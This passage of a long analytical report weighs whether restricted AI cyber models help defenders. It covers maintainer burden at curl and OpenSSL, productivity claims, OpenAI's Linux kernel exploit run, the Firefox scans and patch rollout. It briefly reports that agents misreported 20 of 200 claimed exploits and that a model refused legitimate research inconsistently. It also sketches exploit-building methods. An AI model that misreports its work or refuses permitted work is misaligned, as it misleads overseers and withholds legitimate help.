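The reports also tend to be far too long, often hundreds of lines. Stenberg complains that they repeat themselves and that people still write clearer ones. The code that reproduces the problem is often good, which saves the maintainer some work. The patches are less reliable. A few in the OSS Scanner batch were almost exactly right, but more often someone at curl had to work out the fix. When Stenberg wrote up the results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

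By then the strain had already led curl to change how it handles reports of security flaws. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. More volunteers can now help check reports and write fixes, but attackers can also read the reports before most users have an update. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity, and says the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. Any estimate of net defensive benefit should subtract this added exposure, though it is probably small because the most dangerous flaws stay private.

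Ignoring minor reports would not solve the problem. If curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another body may issue one. Stenberg also thinks that leaving a real flaw unfixed because a machine found it would betray curl's users.

OpenSSL's backlog of open issues has kept growing. The Sovereign Tech Fund paid for two engineers, and the project closed or completed 1,188 issues in a year, Arab48 reports. New issues still outnumbered closed ones in most of the recent months. The backlog includes requests for features and better documentation, so its size doesn't show how many vulnerabilities it contains. The OpenSSL Foundation attributes only part of the rise to AI.

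Sending unreviewed reports only to projects that request them is a reasonable safeguard, but a project has to decide before it knows how many reports will arrive or how useful they will be. curl agreed willingly and was reconsidering within weeks. Letting each project set a monthly limit on the number of reports would make its decision better informed.

Restricted models account for only part of the burden. In March, before Glasswing began, a maintainer told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the developers of core infrastructure projects were all receiving AI-generated reports of real bugs. By the autumn, curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, and Stenberg says every one involved AI to some extent. In November, he counted 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026. At most seven of these came from the May scan, the serious OSS Scanner finding and the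 batch of 45 combined. Anthropic may have reported others separately, but most of the burden probably came from other people using other tools.

### Reports that arrive with a fix

Maintainers can act faster when whoever reports a flaw does more of the work. Trail of Bits, which runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, had filed 2,036 reports across 70 codebases by late August. It counted 466 fixes that maintainers had merged and another 213 awaiting a decision. Maintainers had merged fixes for about 23% of the reports, compared with the 12% of Anthropic's reports that had a patch in November.

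Supplying a fix could plausibly explain the difference, but the programs also differ in their projects and the age of their reports. Patch the Planet's projects chose to take part and may have more active maintainers. Trail of Bits also includes reports that it or the maintainers closed during triage, so readers can't tell from its page how many of the 2,036 were real.

Even a correct patch needs someone to test and release it. In April, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, warned in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that projects were getting stuck developing and releasing fixes. It asked companies to pay for professional triage and to lend expert employees to open-source work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several companies have since formed alliances for this purpose, including a financial-sector group that began in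 June and one that NVIDIA introduced in July.

The organizations that install the fixes are also slow. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey of EU companies that run computer systems for other businesses, in which 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Automatic updates would be quicker, but they can break working systems, and checking AI-written patches may become a bottleneck. In July, ENISA (2026) expected that openly downloadable models could become as capable as the restricted ones within nine to 12 months. A provider on a three-month cycle would have time for only three or four rounds of patching before then.

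## Do the models make defenders more productive?

Restricted models very probably help skilled teams find more flaws in the same time. It is much less clear whether the teams also fix more flaws per hour or dollar, because the companies that praise the models have mostly published results without reporting the time or money spent. The main exception is an October 2026 search of the Linux kernel, for which the computing bill is public but the staff hours apparently are not.

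### What a testable claim includes

For a security team, productivity means the number of confirmed flaws it gets fixed per hour of skilled work. A version in dollars also takes in the price of running the model:

fixed flaws ÷ (hours of work × hourly pay + computing cost)

Suppose a team of four spends 640 hours a month looking for flaws, and finds and fixes eight. With a restricted model, it finds 80 in a month and fixes 24, but two more people spend 320 hours setting up the model and sorting the possible flaws it reports. The total rises to 960 hours, so the hours per fixed flaw fall from 80 to 40. The team could truthfully advertise a tenfold rise in flaws found, a threefold rise in flaws fixed, or a doubling of productivity before counting the cost of the model.

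To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what the task was, what the team achieved in an earlier period, how many hours people worked and what the computing cost. The team also has to report measures of quality, such as how severe the flaws were, how many suspected flaws were false alarms and how many fixes failed. The task matters because a first search of old code, unlike a check of last week's changes, may find flaws that have accumulated for years.

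Most of the best-known claims come from Anthropic's May update on Glasswing. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) and Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) give more detail from two partners. Palo Alto Networks also gave an interview for Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which describes a search of the company's own systems. The first row and the Oracle row come only from Anthropic's summary.

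| Claim | Earlier period | Staff time | Computing cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several Glasswing partners find bugs more than ten times faster | Implied, no figures | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | No figure | No figure | No figure | Fewer false positives than human testers, in Cloudflare's view |
| Palo Alto Networks released over five times its usual number of patches | Usually fewer than 5 CVEs a month | Extensive, no hours | No figure | About 30% false positives |
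| Oracle finds and fixes flaws "multiple times faster" | Implied, no figures | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Customers used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues in its own systems on the first day | No figure | Over 250 people, no hours | No figure | Staff rolled back 0.53% of fixes over the whole effort |

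None of the rows include computing costs or hours, so nobody can calculate productivity from them. Some claims are still much more informative than others.

### What the partners gained

The tenfold figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't name the partners or explain whether they measured bugs per month, per person or per dollar. The figure also covers only finding bugs, not fixing them.

Cloudflare's post describes how its staff ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 of the company's code repositories, but it doesn't say how much they found. The totals of 2,000 and 400 come from Anthropic. Cloudflare had learned earlier that an ordinary coding agent was a poor tool for the job, because one session on a project of 100,000 lines might usefully cover only 0.1% of the places an attacker could target. So it built a harness, software that divides the search into narrow tasks and runs about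 50 agents at once. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding, and later steps merge duplicates and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside.

Engineers had to design and adjust the harness, so any estimate of the effort behind the first scan should include their time. Later scans should take less effort because Cloudflare can reuse it.

The post is good evidence that triage became easier. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview hedged less than earlier models and gave clearer steps for reproducing a bug, often with a working demonstration. But the model sometimes refused legitimate research, then agreed to the same task after an irrelevant change. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened or how long the repairs took. It also points out that a faster model can't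 shorten every step. A company that needs a day to test that a change has broken nothing can't patch in two hours without skipping the test.

Palo Alto Networks provides the best comparison with an earlier period, but it has been reported in two ways. In its post, the company compares 26 CVEs, covering 75 issues, with a usual monthly volume of fewer than five CVEs, which gives the figure of "over five times". Axios compares the 75 vulnerabilities with a usual five to ten a month and gets more than seven times.

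A critical blog, flyingpenguin, went through Palo Alto Networks' advisory feed and found only 23 CVEs from that day, three rated high and none critical. Three of the 23 belong to a product line the company acquired with CyberArk, and the company had said that its total left out CyberArk's flaws. Without those three, the count is 20, still at least four times the usual number.

The larger problem is that Palo Alto Networks compared ordinary months to its first full scan of more than 130 products with the new models, so the total may include many flaws that had been there for years. The company said in May that it was already scanning the products again. The results of the second and third scans would show how much of the increase lasts.

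Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that his staff had also spent "a tremendous amount of time" building their harness for the scan. False positives averaged roughly 30%, though the rate varied widely with the information researchers gave the models. At that average, 75 real flaws would come with about 32 false ones. The company also used a public model, so the results can't be credited to the restricted models alone.

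Palo Alto Networks claimed in an earlier post, according to Digital Today, that three weeks of analysis with the models was comparable to a year of manual penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. That would be about 17 times faster in calendar time. The number of people in each case isn't given, so the gain per hour of work could be much smaller.

Anthropic takes the size of Palo Alto Networks' release as a sign that patched software is reaching users "much more quickly". A large release shows that a company has fixed many flaws, but not how long each fix took or when customers installed it. Palo Alto Networks had updated the products it runs online, but had only made patches available for the products that customers run themselves.

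Oracle's claim is too vague to assess, since "multiple times faster" could mean twice or 20 times as fast. The Claude Security figure of 2,100 patches is more specific, but it concerns a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, so it isn't evidence about verified access. It works out at about 100 patches a day across all customers, but Anthropic doesn't say how many customers there were, so it's unclear whether that is a lot for each one. Anthropic also says these customers were faster than open-source maintainers in large part because they were fixing their own code.

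OpenAI's internal search involved more than 250 people across over 100 service areas. If all of them had worked eight hours on the first day, the 53 issues closed that day would have taken about 38 hours of work each. The real figure is probably lower, because many people were doing other things, such as listing the company's systems. Some of the 53 issues may have been already known, since OpenAI began by gathering existing findings into a shared backlog.

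OpenAI published unusually detailed quality figures for this search. Its agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in running software. After that test, the false positive rate was 0.81%. The agents wrote all the patches, and the low rollback rate of 0.53% suggests that few caused obvious trouble. But OpenAI found that some patches its engineers had merged were not yet running on all its machines. It did not publish the total number of findings or fixes, so the rollback rate could mean one bad fix in about 190 or ten in 1,900.

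### The Linux kernel run

The kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In mid-October, OpenAI's security researchers used the model that became GPT‑6 Cyber to look for flaws in the Linux kernel that would give an ordinary user "root" access, meaning full control of the machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the results of each step:

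| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Agents searched that code for flaws | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Agents tried to trigger each candidate on isolated virtual machines | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Agents tried to turn the most promising flaws into exploits | 1,169 working root exploits |
| OpenAI grouped exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

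The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, the price a customer would pay to use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. That is about $530 per candidate, $700 per reproduced flaw or $1,280 per distinct root exploit. The last figure slightly overstates the cost of a root exploit, because the run also produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information.

The cost per exploit fell by nearly 60% between July and the October run. In July, the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*. OpenAI may have improved the instructions and the surrounding software in those three months, as well as the model.

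An early run showed why people still have to check the agents' work. The agents claimed 200 root exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the intended one. Patching the intended flaw would not have stopped those 20 exploits. OpenAI then added an automatic check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

### How many of the 948 flaws have a fix?

OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each flaw they found in the Linux kernel, but only a small share of the flaws had been fixed in the kernel itself when OpenAI finished its analysis. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* implies in its headline that all of them had been, and ENTER.CO writes that the system "identified and patched" 948.

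According to Help Net Security, 61 of the 948 flaws had a fix in the main version of the kernel ten days after the run began, and 43 had one waiting in a staging area. People were reporting and publicly discussing another 299. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 545 had not reached any of these stages.

It isn't clear that the 61 fixes resulted from OpenAI's work. Help Net Security presents them as evidence of how fast the maintainers respond, while TechRadar takes them as a sign that some of the flaws weren't new. Hackaday says that other contributors patched more than 100 different privilege escalation bugs during those ten days, which is probably the sum of the 61 and the 43. OpenAI thanked the wider security community for contributing its own findings, which suggests that other people had found at least some of the same flaws. If other people had found all 403 flaws that were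 fixed, staged or under discussion, 43% of the run's results would have been found without OpenAI.

The number of fixes has probably risen since then. OpenAI has sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports and that this "sounds lovely if true" (ITPro, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*). His remark is encouraging, though it isn't specifically about OpenAI's reports.

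Even an accepted fix takes time to reach users, because most people get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat. Hackaday describes a severe kernel flaw, CVE-2026-98432, that a researcher at Anthropic reported. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable.

### Why cost per exploit is not cost per fix

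The $1,280 is the cost of finding one flaw and proving that it is dangerous. Dividing the same bill by the 61 fixes in the main kernel gives about $19,900 per fix. If other people made those fixes, the run had produced no confirmed fixes after ten days, and its cost per fix was still unknown. If the maintainers eventually accept patches for all 948 flaws, the computing cost per fix will fall to $1,280.

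Labor is an additional cost. OpenAI's staff built the system, and its security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers. Maintainers, distributors and system administrators then do further work. Press accounts of the run don't include the hours any of these people worked.

If a reviewer needs four hours per flaw, reviewing 948 flaws would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that adds $400 to the cost of each flaw. At two working days per flaw, the review would cost about $1.5 million, more than the computing. Stenberg's estimate for curl, "hours to days" per report, covers both cases. These figures are for one round of review, but each flaw goes through at least two, at OpenAI and among the maintainers.

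Some of this labor falls on the kernel's maintainers, who didn't choose the project. Hackaday acknowledges that burden but welcomes the money, because open-source developers have long asked the companies that use their work to help support it. It considers the patches reasonably accurate, partly because Torvalds would probably have complained loudly if they weren't. That is a fair guess, but a count of accepted and rejected patches would be far better evidence.

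The bill also leaves out OpenAI's earlier attempts, including the July run. A company repeating the search on its own software would have to pay for some trial and error too.

### Comparisons with human work

To show that the run was good value, OpenAI compared it with hacking contests. Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind. At those prices, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* presented the higher figure as what the discoveries would have cost if humans had made them.

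Contest prizes are a poor guide to that cost because they reward rare successes. The price per exploit would surely fall sharply if someone offered 948 at once. Prizes also don't show how long the winners or the unsuccessful contestants worked.

Google's kernelCTF program, which pays for exploits against a hardened version of the kernel, is a somewhat better measure. On an adapted version of the program, OpenAI's system produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The program itself had accepted 26 such exploits in 2026 by early November. OpenAI's system came close in under five days to the total for all the program's participants over about ten months. But this comparison assumes that Google would accept all 21 exploits. The number of hours the participants worked is also unknown, and some participants may have used AI.

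Justicz's discovery of the Ubuntu flaw is a much smaller case, but more of the facts are available. He had once found a flaw in the same code, so he used GPT‑5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue, to look for others as bad or worse. He told Fernholz that the model found the new one in two hours, and the Debian Project, which maintains the code, has released a patch. This is some of the most direct evidence that a restricted model can save a competent person time. But the two hours cover only the model's running time, not any time Justicz spent checking and reporting the flaw. He called the flaw "extremely convoluted and hard for a human to find", which suggests a large saving, but nobody timed a person looking for it without the model.

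None of these cases compares similar teams doing the same security work with and without a restricted model, so the models' effect is hard to separate from other changes made at the same time. OpenAI gave its internal search priority over everything except critical business operations, and more than 250 people with that mandate would probably have fixed a lot with older tools. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare built new harnesses while adopting new models. A company could isolate the effect of a restricted model by randomly assigning its products to two groups with the same staff and budget, then using the model on only one group.

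Research on ordinary programming gives a reason to expect AI to help less with fixing flaws than with finding them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Their study did not cover security work, and it measured releases rather than fixes. But a security patch, like a release, has to be reviewed and tested before anyone can use it, and a model that finds ten times as many flaws leaves people with far more patches to review and test.

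## How much does restricted access add to what public models and other tools find?

Restricted access adds only the flaws that defenders would not have found about as soon without it. It very probably adds some, but nobody seems to have published a test that shows how many. The closest thing to such a test comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 that the public Claude Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. Part of that difference comes from better tools and a larger effort. The advantage is also temporary, because public models keep improving.

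### What defenders could use instead

How much a restricted model adds depends on what defenders would otherwise have used. They might have relied on people reading the code without AI, older tools such as fuzzers, a public model, or the same model with its ordinary safeguards on. The last is the usual alternative for someone who joins a program to get fewer refusals.

Suppose a restricted model finds 100 flaws in a program, and in the same month a fuzzer would have found 15 of them and a public model 60. The restricted model would then find 85 more flaws for a team that has only the fuzzer, but 40 more for a team that already uses the public model. Many of the published claims, including the tenfold increase in bug-finding that several Glasswing partners reported, compare a restricted model with whatever the company did before, so readers can't separate the benefit of restricted access from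 the benefit of using AI at all.

OpenAI's tests of the public GPT‑5.6 Sol and the restricted GPT‑5.6‑Cyber showed that fewer refusals matter a great deal for offensive work. But Anthropic's customers can already ask public models to look for vulnerabilities in source code they own, so a company that only wants to find flaws in its own code may gain little from restricted access. There seems to be no published test of one model on the same real code with and without its safeguards.

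### Firefox 148 and Firefox 150

In February 2026, Anthropic researchers used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs on web pages, and then other parts of the browser. Anthropic says the model reported its first serious memory flaw after 20 minutes. Mozilla later built its own search system and ran an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox. Mozilla got that model through its existing work with Anthropic and was not a Glasswing partner, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026).

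The table combines Anthropic's account with three from Mozilla: *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, *The zero-days are numbered* and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, public | Early Claude Mythos Preview, restricted |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Code searched | JavaScript engine first, nearly 6,000 C++ files in all | Selected files and functions, no total |
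| Duration | Two weeks | No figure |
| Computing cost of the search | No figure | No figure |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 180 |

Anthropic describes the second result as over ten times the first. The arithmetic is right, and minor bugs don't explain the gap, since high-severity flaws rose almost 13-fold. But Mozilla had found more than 22 flaws by then. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that its team found "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" after Anthropic's first batch. Most of these probably came from Opus 4.6, the first model Mozilla used in its own system. If "dozens" means 24 to 60, Mythos Preview found about three to six times as many flaws as the earlier work.

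The search method also improved between the two runs. After fixing the bugs in Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing systems. Through the harness, Mozilla gives a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Running the test filters out many false alarms. Mozilla then ran many of these searches in parallel and connected them to its systems for removing duplicates and shipping fixes. Mozilla credits the improvement to both more capable models and better techniques for using them, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

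The harness also searched for sandbox escapes, a kind of flaw that is hard to find in other ways. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. Mozilla let the model change the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker already controlled it, and then look for a way out. Anthropic's account of the February run doesn't describe a similar search.

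The order of the runs could bias the comparison in either direction. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had fixed some of the easier flaws, which left fewer to find, but the team had also spent weeks learning what worked. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and a smaller team might have shipped far fewer fixes in the same release.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a somewhat fairer comparison. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Mythos Preview found about 308 of them, other models in the same pipeline found about 37, other internal techniques such as fuzzing found about 37, and outsiders reported 41. Mythos Preview therefore found about eight times as many as the other models. This still isn't a controlled test, because Mozilla doesn't say how it divided computing time among the models and had good reason to give its newest one most of it.

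Mozilla could still run the missing test by giving Opus 4.6 the finished harness, the same files and the same budget, and counting how many of the 271 flaws the model finds. The old source code is public, and Mozilla says that swapping models is trivial once the pipeline exists. Opus 4.6 came out before Mozilla fixed the flaws, so it can't have learned about them in training.

### Fuzzers and human researchers

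The increase is very large compared with using no AI. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. Anthropic says the 14 high-severity flaws from February equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, which implies a total of slightly more than 70 for that year. The 180 in Firefox 150 would be about two and a half times that total.

Fuzzers missed one of the flaws for years. A web page can set a table cell to span all the rows below it. Firefox stored the cell's height in a field that could only hold numbers up to 65,535, and it had a check to keep the number within that limit. The check didn't cover the "all rows" setting, so a page could get around it by using that setting and then adding more than 65,535 rows. The test that triggers the bug is tiny, but a fuzzer has to produce that exact combination by chance, while a model can find the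 gap in the check by reading the code.

This advantage over fuzzers doesn't depend on a restricted model. Mozilla found that some of the minor bugs from February were the kind fuzzers usually catch, but that Opus 4.6 had also identified types of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Some of the gain attributed to Mythos Preview was therefore already available to anyone with a Claude account.

Human experts are slower, but they may be able to find everything the model can. Mozilla wrote in April that elite human researchers could have found every bug it had seen. Such researchers are scarce, so many of the flaws would probably have stayed in Firefox for a long time. One in the list was already 20 years old. Good design also stopped some attacks without anyone finding a flaw. In the logs, Mozilla's engineers saw the model repeatedly try an escape route they had already closed by locking certain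 shared objects.

### Can small public models find the same flaws?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview comes from Stanislav Fort, the founder of Aisle, a security firm with a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted when presenting Mythos Preview.

The easier one was CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw. The faulty function copies a user's credentials from a network message into a 128-byte space. A header already takes up 32 of those bytes, and the function never checks that the credentials fit in the remaining 96. All eight models spotted the problem, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

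The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Recognizing it requires reasoning about how very large numbers wrap around to negative ones. Only one of the eight models reconstructed the whole problem, and another labeled the code safe.

The obvious objection is that Fort did the hard part for the models. FreeBSD's kernel has millions of lines of code, and he showed them only the relevant function, told them it handled data from the network, and asked about vulnerabilities. Fort acknowledges that this didn't test whether the models could find flaws unaided.

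A reader then suggested showing the models the function after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort ran six models three times each, and most of them still reported a vulnerability. A model that calls both versions vulnerable hasn't distinguished the flaw from safe code.

*System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that Fort built in response to the first objection. One step writes a short security briefing on a file, the next looks for bugs in the file, and a third reviews each suspected bug several times to filter out false alarms. Fort tested the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. He again used six models with three runs each, but only three of the models were the same as in the earlier test.

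| What the models saw | Reported the flaw in the old code | Correctly ignored the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty function alone | 18 of 18 runs | 6 of 18 runs |
| The whole file, with the scanner | 13 of 18 runs | 17 of 18 runs |

The second row is much stronger evidence because, although the models missed the flaw more often, their reports of it were a useful sign that it was there. The result also supports Fort's main argument that the system around a model can matter as much as the model.

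Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with one of OpenAI's smallest public models. Hundreds of suspected bugs remained after the automatic review. With help from coding assistants, his team examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest and found several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing confirmed at least one of them. All the weekend's computing, including the tests and a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

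This shows that cheap public models can find new bugs in well-known code, but it doesn't show that they can replace Mythos Preview. Fort built the scanner after Anthropic announced the FreeBSD flaw, and tuned it for the same broad type of memory error. His test on one file also doesn't show whether the flaw would have ranked among the top 40 in a full scan, so someone who reviewed only those 40 might have missed it. He says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that Aisle's full system has found.

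Other attempts have had mixed results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both appeared to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made that less clear. The Decoder reports that Vidoc reproduced the OpenBSD flaw with Opus 4.6 in all three runs, while GPT‑5.4 failed every time. Opus 4.6 had been public for two months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but anyone reproducing a published flaw already knows there is one to find.

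Aisle's own record may be better evidence, because nobody had told it where the flaws were. In April, Fort reported that Aisle's system, which uses models from several developers, had earned more than 180 CVEs since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL and five in curl. At that time, VulnCheck could credit only 40 CVEs to Anthropic. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* also cites a Berkeley ranking that puts Aisle first in three of eight categories. The CVE credits are public, but Aisle had longer to collect them, and many of Anthropic's findings were still under embargo. The comparison shows that a skilled team can find many flaws without Mythos Preview, but not how many more that team would find with it.

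curl's Daniel Stenberg came to a similar view from the receiving end, since he saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools. Anthropic itself accepts that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. It claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

### The larger gap in building exploits

The evidence that a restricted model has an advantage is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, and both exploits worked only with some of the browser's protections switched off.

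Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit included a step that smaller, cheaper models missed. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the overflow left room for about 304, so Mythos Preview split them across 15 network requests. When Fort explained the size limit to the small models, none proposed this. Several suggested other ways around it, which he didn't test. He considers this creative step Mythos Preview's real advantage, though he expects that better tools would narrow the gap.

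Defenders need exploits less often than attackers do. Mozilla generally doesn't build them, and rates a flaw as high severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error. It could fix its 271 flaws without an exploit for each. An exploit can still help a maintainer decide which of 500 reports to read first.

General models can also quickly overtake restricted ones at developing exploits. TechRadar notes that OpenAI compared its October kernel run with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a restricted model that had developed 24 exploits for gaining root access. In July, the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol produced 166, so this ability no longer required a specialized model. However, OpenAI may have changed its method and budget between these efforts, and the public version of Sol refuses most such work.

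### When other people find the same flaws

If several people find the same flaw within weeks of each other, each discovery adds little. Garrity found that 18 flaws had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 findings then marked as fixed, they made up about 9% of that total.

The true share of rediscovered flaws is probably higher, because Garrity could see only entries that Anthropic had revealed and counted only flaws that someone had fixed before the report arrived. But some of the 18 fixes may have been accidental, since a developer can remove a flaw unknowingly while rewriting old code. Garrity attributes these overlaps to Anthropic's backlog and expects more of them as findings wait. If he is right, Mythos Preview may have found some of these flaws first without getting them fixed any sooner.

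The Linux kernel results are harder to interpret because reports conflict on whether OpenAI found the 100 or so flaws that developers dealt with during its ten-day run. Hackaday treats them as separate from OpenAI's findings, while Help Net Security, TechRadar and ENTER.CO count them among those findings.

If the flaws were the same, other people were finding part of what OpenAI found at almost the same time, so the restricted model added less than its total suggests. If they were different, two large searches of the same code hardly overlapped, and most of OpenAI's findings might have stayed hidden without its run. The first reading has more support, but a list matching OpenAI's 948 flaws to the kernel's fixes would show which is correct.

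Even a complete overlap with other contributors' findings wouldn't prove that public models were good enough. Some of those contributors may also have had restricted models, and Anthropic's researchers certainly report kernel flaws. If Anthropic and OpenAI both find a flaw that no public model can, each program adds little beyond the other, but together they add a finding that public models would have missed.

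### How long does the head start last?

Restricted access gives defenders a head start if they can find and fix flaws before attackers get a model of similar ability. The release of a similarly able open-weight model is a natural measure of when attackers get one, because they can use it without safeguards.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The current estimate comes from comparing GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short exercises in skills such as vulnerability research, GLM‑5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against a company network, it got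 about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

By June, anyone could download a model that did about as well on the short exercises as Opus 4.6, which had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The exercises aren't real software, so the downloadable model might not get similar results on a browser. But a defender who had counted on attackers not having access to Opus 4.6 would have had that advantage for only about four months.

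If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warns that the earlier gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5, which were among the largest jumps in ability it had ever measured. ENISA's July forecast of nine to 12 months would put the date between April and July 2027.

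Defenders without special access also may not have to wait for an open-weight model, because OpenAI offered GPT‑5.5 to the public, with safeguards, in the same spring that Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview. For work the safeguards permit, such as reviewing one's own code, the benefit of Mythos Preview may have shrunk within weeks.

Mozilla used its head start to ship fixes in Firefox 150 around 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Going by AISI's range, users who updated promptly had those fixes about three and a half to six and a half months before attackers could download a comparable model.

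For much open-source software, the same period is too short. If Anthropic finds a flaw in April, reports it in September after a long wait for review, and the maintainer needs until November to release a fix, all seven months pass before any user can install it. Many organizations then take another three months or more to do so. Publishing the fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Cybernews quotes OpenAI's prediction that "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". If so, organizations that are slow to install the fix could lose their protection well before open-weight models catch up.

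Mozilla is more optimistic about the long run. It argues that a program has a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now find them all, so even a short head start could have a permanent effect. Firefox hasn't reached that point. In the autumn, GPT‑6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in it, even after earlier models had been used to search it for months. Some may have been in new code, and others may have taken a stronger model to find.

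For now, each new restricted model seems to give defenders one more early search for vulnerabilities, with a few months to act on the results. This helps a company like Mozilla a lot, because it can fix its own code and update most users automatically. A small utility that runs old equipment and depends on its supplier for patches may not benefit at all unless the supplier issues them first.

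## Have attacks become harder or rarer?

Public data so far show no sign that attacks have become rarer. Garrity reports that VulnCheck found new evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Attacks on some software have probably become harder, especially where the maker can send fixes to users automatically, as Mozilla does with Firefox. But many of the fixes that restricted models have led to are probably not yet installed on the machines that need them.

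### From patch to installation

A patch protects a machine only once that machine is running it, and until then it can help attackers find the flaw.

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* shows that the speed of patching depends heavily on who installs the update. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed a serious flaw known as PHP2Shell. IPinfo, which measures the internet from its own servers, then checked the PHP version of 87,865 live websites every day for two weeks. Where a hosting company installed updates, 96% of sites had a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers, where owners install updates themselves, 13% had one after two days and 23% after two weeks. Five days after the fix, CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

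These shares are minimums, because some servers are patched without a change in the version number they report. IPinfo doubts that this explains most of the gap. Two-thirds of the cloud sites that didn't change were already at least four releases behind.

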